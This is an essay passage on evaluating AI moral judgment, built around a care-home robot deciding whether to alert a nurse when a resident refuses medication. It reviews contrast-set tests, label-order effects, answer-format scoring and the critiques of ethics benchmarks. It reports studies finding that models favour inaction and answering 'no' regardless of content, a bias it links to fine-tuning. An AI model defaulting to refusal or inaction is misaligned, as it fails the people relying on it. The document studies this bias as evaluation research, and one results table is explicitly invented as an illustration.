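*Moral Stories* (2020) introduced a dataset of seven-sentence narratives. Each gives a norm, a situation, a person's intention, an action that respects the norm, an action that violates it, and the likely consequence of each action. Fitzgerald built the contrast set by altering the first 333 stories in four ways, to test a classifier trained to label such actions as moral or immoral.

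| Change | Should the label change? | Altered examples | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test) | | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| People's names or genders | No | 324 | 100% |
| The norm | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Loaded wording | No | 328 | 71.7% |
| A relevant fact | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

The last figure means that the classifier changed its label in about half of the stories where it should have, although it looks like the result of guessing. A classifier that ignored every changed fact would repeat its old labels and score close to zero. This classifier did worst when only an object changed, handling six of 23 such changes correctly. In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, which Fitzgerald replaced with candy cigarettes.

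Some of the loaded wording stated the wrong answer, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". The classifier labelled 77% of these examples correctly, but only 59% of those with subtler wording. Part of that gap may be reasonable. Fitzgerald acknowledges that "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children" suggests an easy chance to donate the clothes, which "throwing away children's clothes" does not. A reader might fairly judge the two actions differently.

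One person wrote the alterations and chose the new labels, and the classifier is a small, old model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often current language models make these mistakes. They do show that a respectable average, here 84% on the altered examples, can hide such mistakes.

### Order, labels and the word "no"

Language models' answers can also depend on how a question presents its options. An earlier study asked models whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare, and drew conclusions about their moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

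They also found that the original scenarios spread features unevenly across the labels. If elderly people appear more often under "Case 1", a model that tends to pick "Case 1" regardless of content will appear to treat people differently by age. Llama 2 is now very old, but swapping the order and the labels is still an easy check to run on any model.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two further biases. The models they tested favoured inaction more strongly than people did (omission bias) and tended to answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call and when asked whether you should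 stay on it. Cheung and colleagues think these biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

A designer can separate omission bias from a tendency to say "no" by asking about Ben in two ways. If the question is "Should the robot notify Dana?", both biases favour silence. If it is "Should the robot keep this to itself?", omission bias still favours silence, but the tendency to say "no" favours notifying her.

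Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias in eight models with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a car has badly injured a deer. In the first version, your friend will put the deer down only if you ask. In the second, your friend is about to do it and will stop only if you ask. A model that says "no" to intervening both times leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other. Saying "yes" both times is just as inconsistent. Here are the results for four of the models:

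| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias of the eight models, but Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent, because Gemini often intervened in both versions. In each of the three families tested at two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. For Qwen3.5, the newest family, the rate was 27% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger.

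These rates are higher than a designer should expect on everyday questions. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only scenarios in which at least two of them consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average omission bias was about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the whole pool. The design also makes the two biases hard to tell apart. Inaction is always the "no" answer, so a model that said "no" to everything would appear to have an omission bias of 100%. A third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help to separate them.

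They also tried to reduce the bias with prompts. Asking the model to state a moral principle before answering made it more consistent on average, but it also intervened more often in both versions. Asking it to answer and then argue against its answer increased omission bias. The order of the steps seems to matter, since a model that has already said "no" may then defend that answer.

### When the answer format lowers the score

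A low score can also come from the test itself. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave twelve models passages from encyclopedia articles on ethical theories and asked them to supply either the conclusion of an argument or its premises. The models' F1 scores were low, ranging from 0.39 to 0.51.

Reading one model's reasoning suggested that much of the problem was formatting. If a passage supports one conclusion and a model lists four, including the right one, the model's recall is 1 but its precision is only 0.25, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4. A model could even score zero for splitting "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims.

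The team then tried other instructions on five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with its best format, but this method favours the models because the team picked that format after seeing the results. When all five received the same instructions, which explained the scoring and gave the number of premises to find, their average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Format therefore explains part of the low scores, but nobody knows how much of the rest is due to poor reasoning. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with a human's. No people took the test for comparison.

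No format works well for every model either. Asking for exactly one conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but cut Gemini's score to 0.20. A designer should try several formats on practice cases and choose one before the real test.

Removing the source passage did little harm to the models' performance and often improved it, presumably because the arguments were already in their training data. Published moral dilemmas have the same drawback when used as tests, so the care home should use refusals that have never appeared online.

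### Scenarios with the facts picked out

Even well-designed tests usually begin after someone has decided which facts matter. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and counted only one that gave a model a raw stream of information and left it to find the morally relevant details.

All but one of the papers assessed verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Only three tested whether a model could detect when it needed more information. None examined whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

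Prepared scenarios remove the hardest step for both approaches, which is connecting the relevant facts. If a scenario says "Ben refuses his pill because he wrongly believes it destroys memory," a language model only has to respond to the false belief, and an engineer can copy it into an ontology almost word for word. At home, Ben might repeat his neighbour's rumour about the pill at six o'clock, watch television, complain about the soup and say "not for me" when the robot brings the pill at eight. A person or a system then has to connect the rumour with the refusal. The second experiment by Kilov and colleagues showed that success on prepared scenarios doesn't guarantee that a model can do this.

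Existing comparisons don't fill the gap. SIROCCO's comparison with text retrieval and the 2026 ablation of context features both used cases that someone had already written up.

### A fair comparison

Suppose the home wants to compare a rule-based robot with one that relies on a language model. Both should start from the same raw record of an evening, including what people said and what the robot's sensors detected. Anyone who encodes facts for the rules should work from that record without knowing what the test is about, and their hours should count as part of the work that system requires. Both teams should stop changing their systems before they see the test.

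The test needs 100 pairs of records that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether Ben believes the rumour. Nurses judge each record separately, and the home keeps only the pairs where they agree the verdict should change. The test also needs 100 pairs that differ only in wording, the order of details or the way the question presents the options. Either system may abstain and call a nurse.

Nurses who built neither system should write the pairs. Fitzgerald, following the researchers who proposed contrast sets, thinks a dataset's creators are best placed to write its contrast set because they know its gaps. That is good advice for improving a single system, but in a comparison, the people who wrote the rules might write pairs only about concepts they had already included.

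The invented results below include a third robot, which always notifies Dana. A changed-fact pair counts as wrong if either verdict is wrong, and as an abstention if the system abstained at least once and made no mistake.

| | Rules | Language model | Always notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed fact:** both right | 62 | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong | 8 | 18 | 100 |
| Abstained | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| **Changed wording:** same verdict | 72 | 85 | 100 |
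| Different verdicts | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| Abstained at least once | 25 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that always notifies Dana shows why the home needs both kinds of pair. It is perfectly consistent and gets half of the individual changed-fact records right, but it never responds to the fact that matters.

The choice between the other two depends on how the home treats abstentions. The language model gets more pairs right, 80 against 62. If the home leaves out abstentions, the rules do better, with 62 of 70 pairs right (89%) against 80 of 98 (82%). Neither comparison accounts for how bad each kind of failure is. If an abstention takes one unit of Dana's time and a wrong pair is *c* times as bad, the rules' failures total 30 + 8*c* units and the language model's total 2 + 18*c*. These are equal when *c* = 2.8, so the home should prefer the rules if a wrong pair is more than 2.8 times as bad as an abstention.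 At night, with no nurse to call, an abstention may be as bad as a mistake, and the language model would be the better choice.

The home should not draw strong conclusions from small differences. With 100 pairs, an observed gap of ten wrong pairs is compatible with a true gap of about one to 19. Language models can also give different answers to an identical question. If the model changes its verdict on five of 100 exact repeats, about five of its 14 changes on reworded pairs might have happened without the rewording.

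A second run with corrected inputs can locate the faults. Suppose the home corrects the encoded facts in the 38 changed-fact pairs that the rules got wrong, and the rules then get 25 of them right. Those 25 failures came from input encoding, and the other 13 call for new concepts or exceptions. The original scores should still stand, because nobody will correct the facts for the robot when it is in use.

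The home also needs to have the reasons graded by people who don't know which system gave them. Graders could first check whether each explanation mentions the fact that changed. Suppose both systems get the same 55 changed-fact pairs right, and the rules' explanations mention the changed fact in 52 of those pairs, while the language model's do so in 43. The model then got 12 pairs right without citing the fact that should have decided its verdicts.

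To compare quality more broadly, graders could choose the better of two explanations, as participants did in the experiments by Kilov and colleagues. On average, nearly three-quarters of the participants who saw the same comparison agreed, so each pair needs several graders. Graders may also prefer a fluent paragraph to a terse list of facts that contains better reasons. Kilov and colleagues suggest having a language model rewrite the human answers in their experiments so that the styles match. The home could do the same with the rules' explanations, but somebody would have to check that the model hadn't added a reason.

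### Testing without agreed answers

All of this assumes that nurses can agree on some verdicts. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics* (2025) that a benchmark for whether a system is ethical is impossible. Many tests use moral dilemmas, but philosophers designed those to bring out conflicts between theories. A utilitarian would push one person off a bridge to save five, while a Kantian would forbid it, so anyone writing an answer key has to choose between the theories. LaCroix and Luccioni add that such benchmarks assume moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, usually with no argument for it. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, and saying whose values they are.

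Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. Snoswell and colleagues warn that combining reasonable people's judgments can produce an inconsistent set. Suppose three nurses agree that the robot should notify someone exactly when a refusal is uninformed and the risk is serious:

| | Uninformed? | Serious risk? | Notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Third nurse | No | Yes | No |
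| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each nurse is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for notifying someone, and a different majority rejects the conclusion that someone should be notified. A robot trained to match the majority on all three questions would learn to contradict the nurses' policy.

This objection is strong against a single score for how ethical a system is, but much weaker against the tests a care home needs. The home can write down its policy and test whether the robot follows it, without claiming that every reasonable person would endorse it. This fits LaCroix and Luccioni's advice, because the result is explicitly about the home's values.

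Other tests need even less agreement. The right verdict on Ben's refusal shouldn't depend on whether the report says "declined" or "wouldn't cooperate", so the wording pairs can include even the most disputed refusals. Nurses who disagree about when to notify Dana may agree that a false belief strengthens the case for doing so. If the robot notifies her when Ben understands his pill but doesn't when he believes the rumour, and nothing else has changed, it is wrong on all their views.

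Snoswell and colleagues propose judging a system by whether it is reasonable. A reasonable system should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them adequately, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. Setting the acceptable range still takes judgment, but people can often agree on what lies outside it. If three of five nurses would notify Dana and two would leave Ben alone, the home could accept either verdict from a robot, but it should still fail a robot that hides the pill in Ben's soup.
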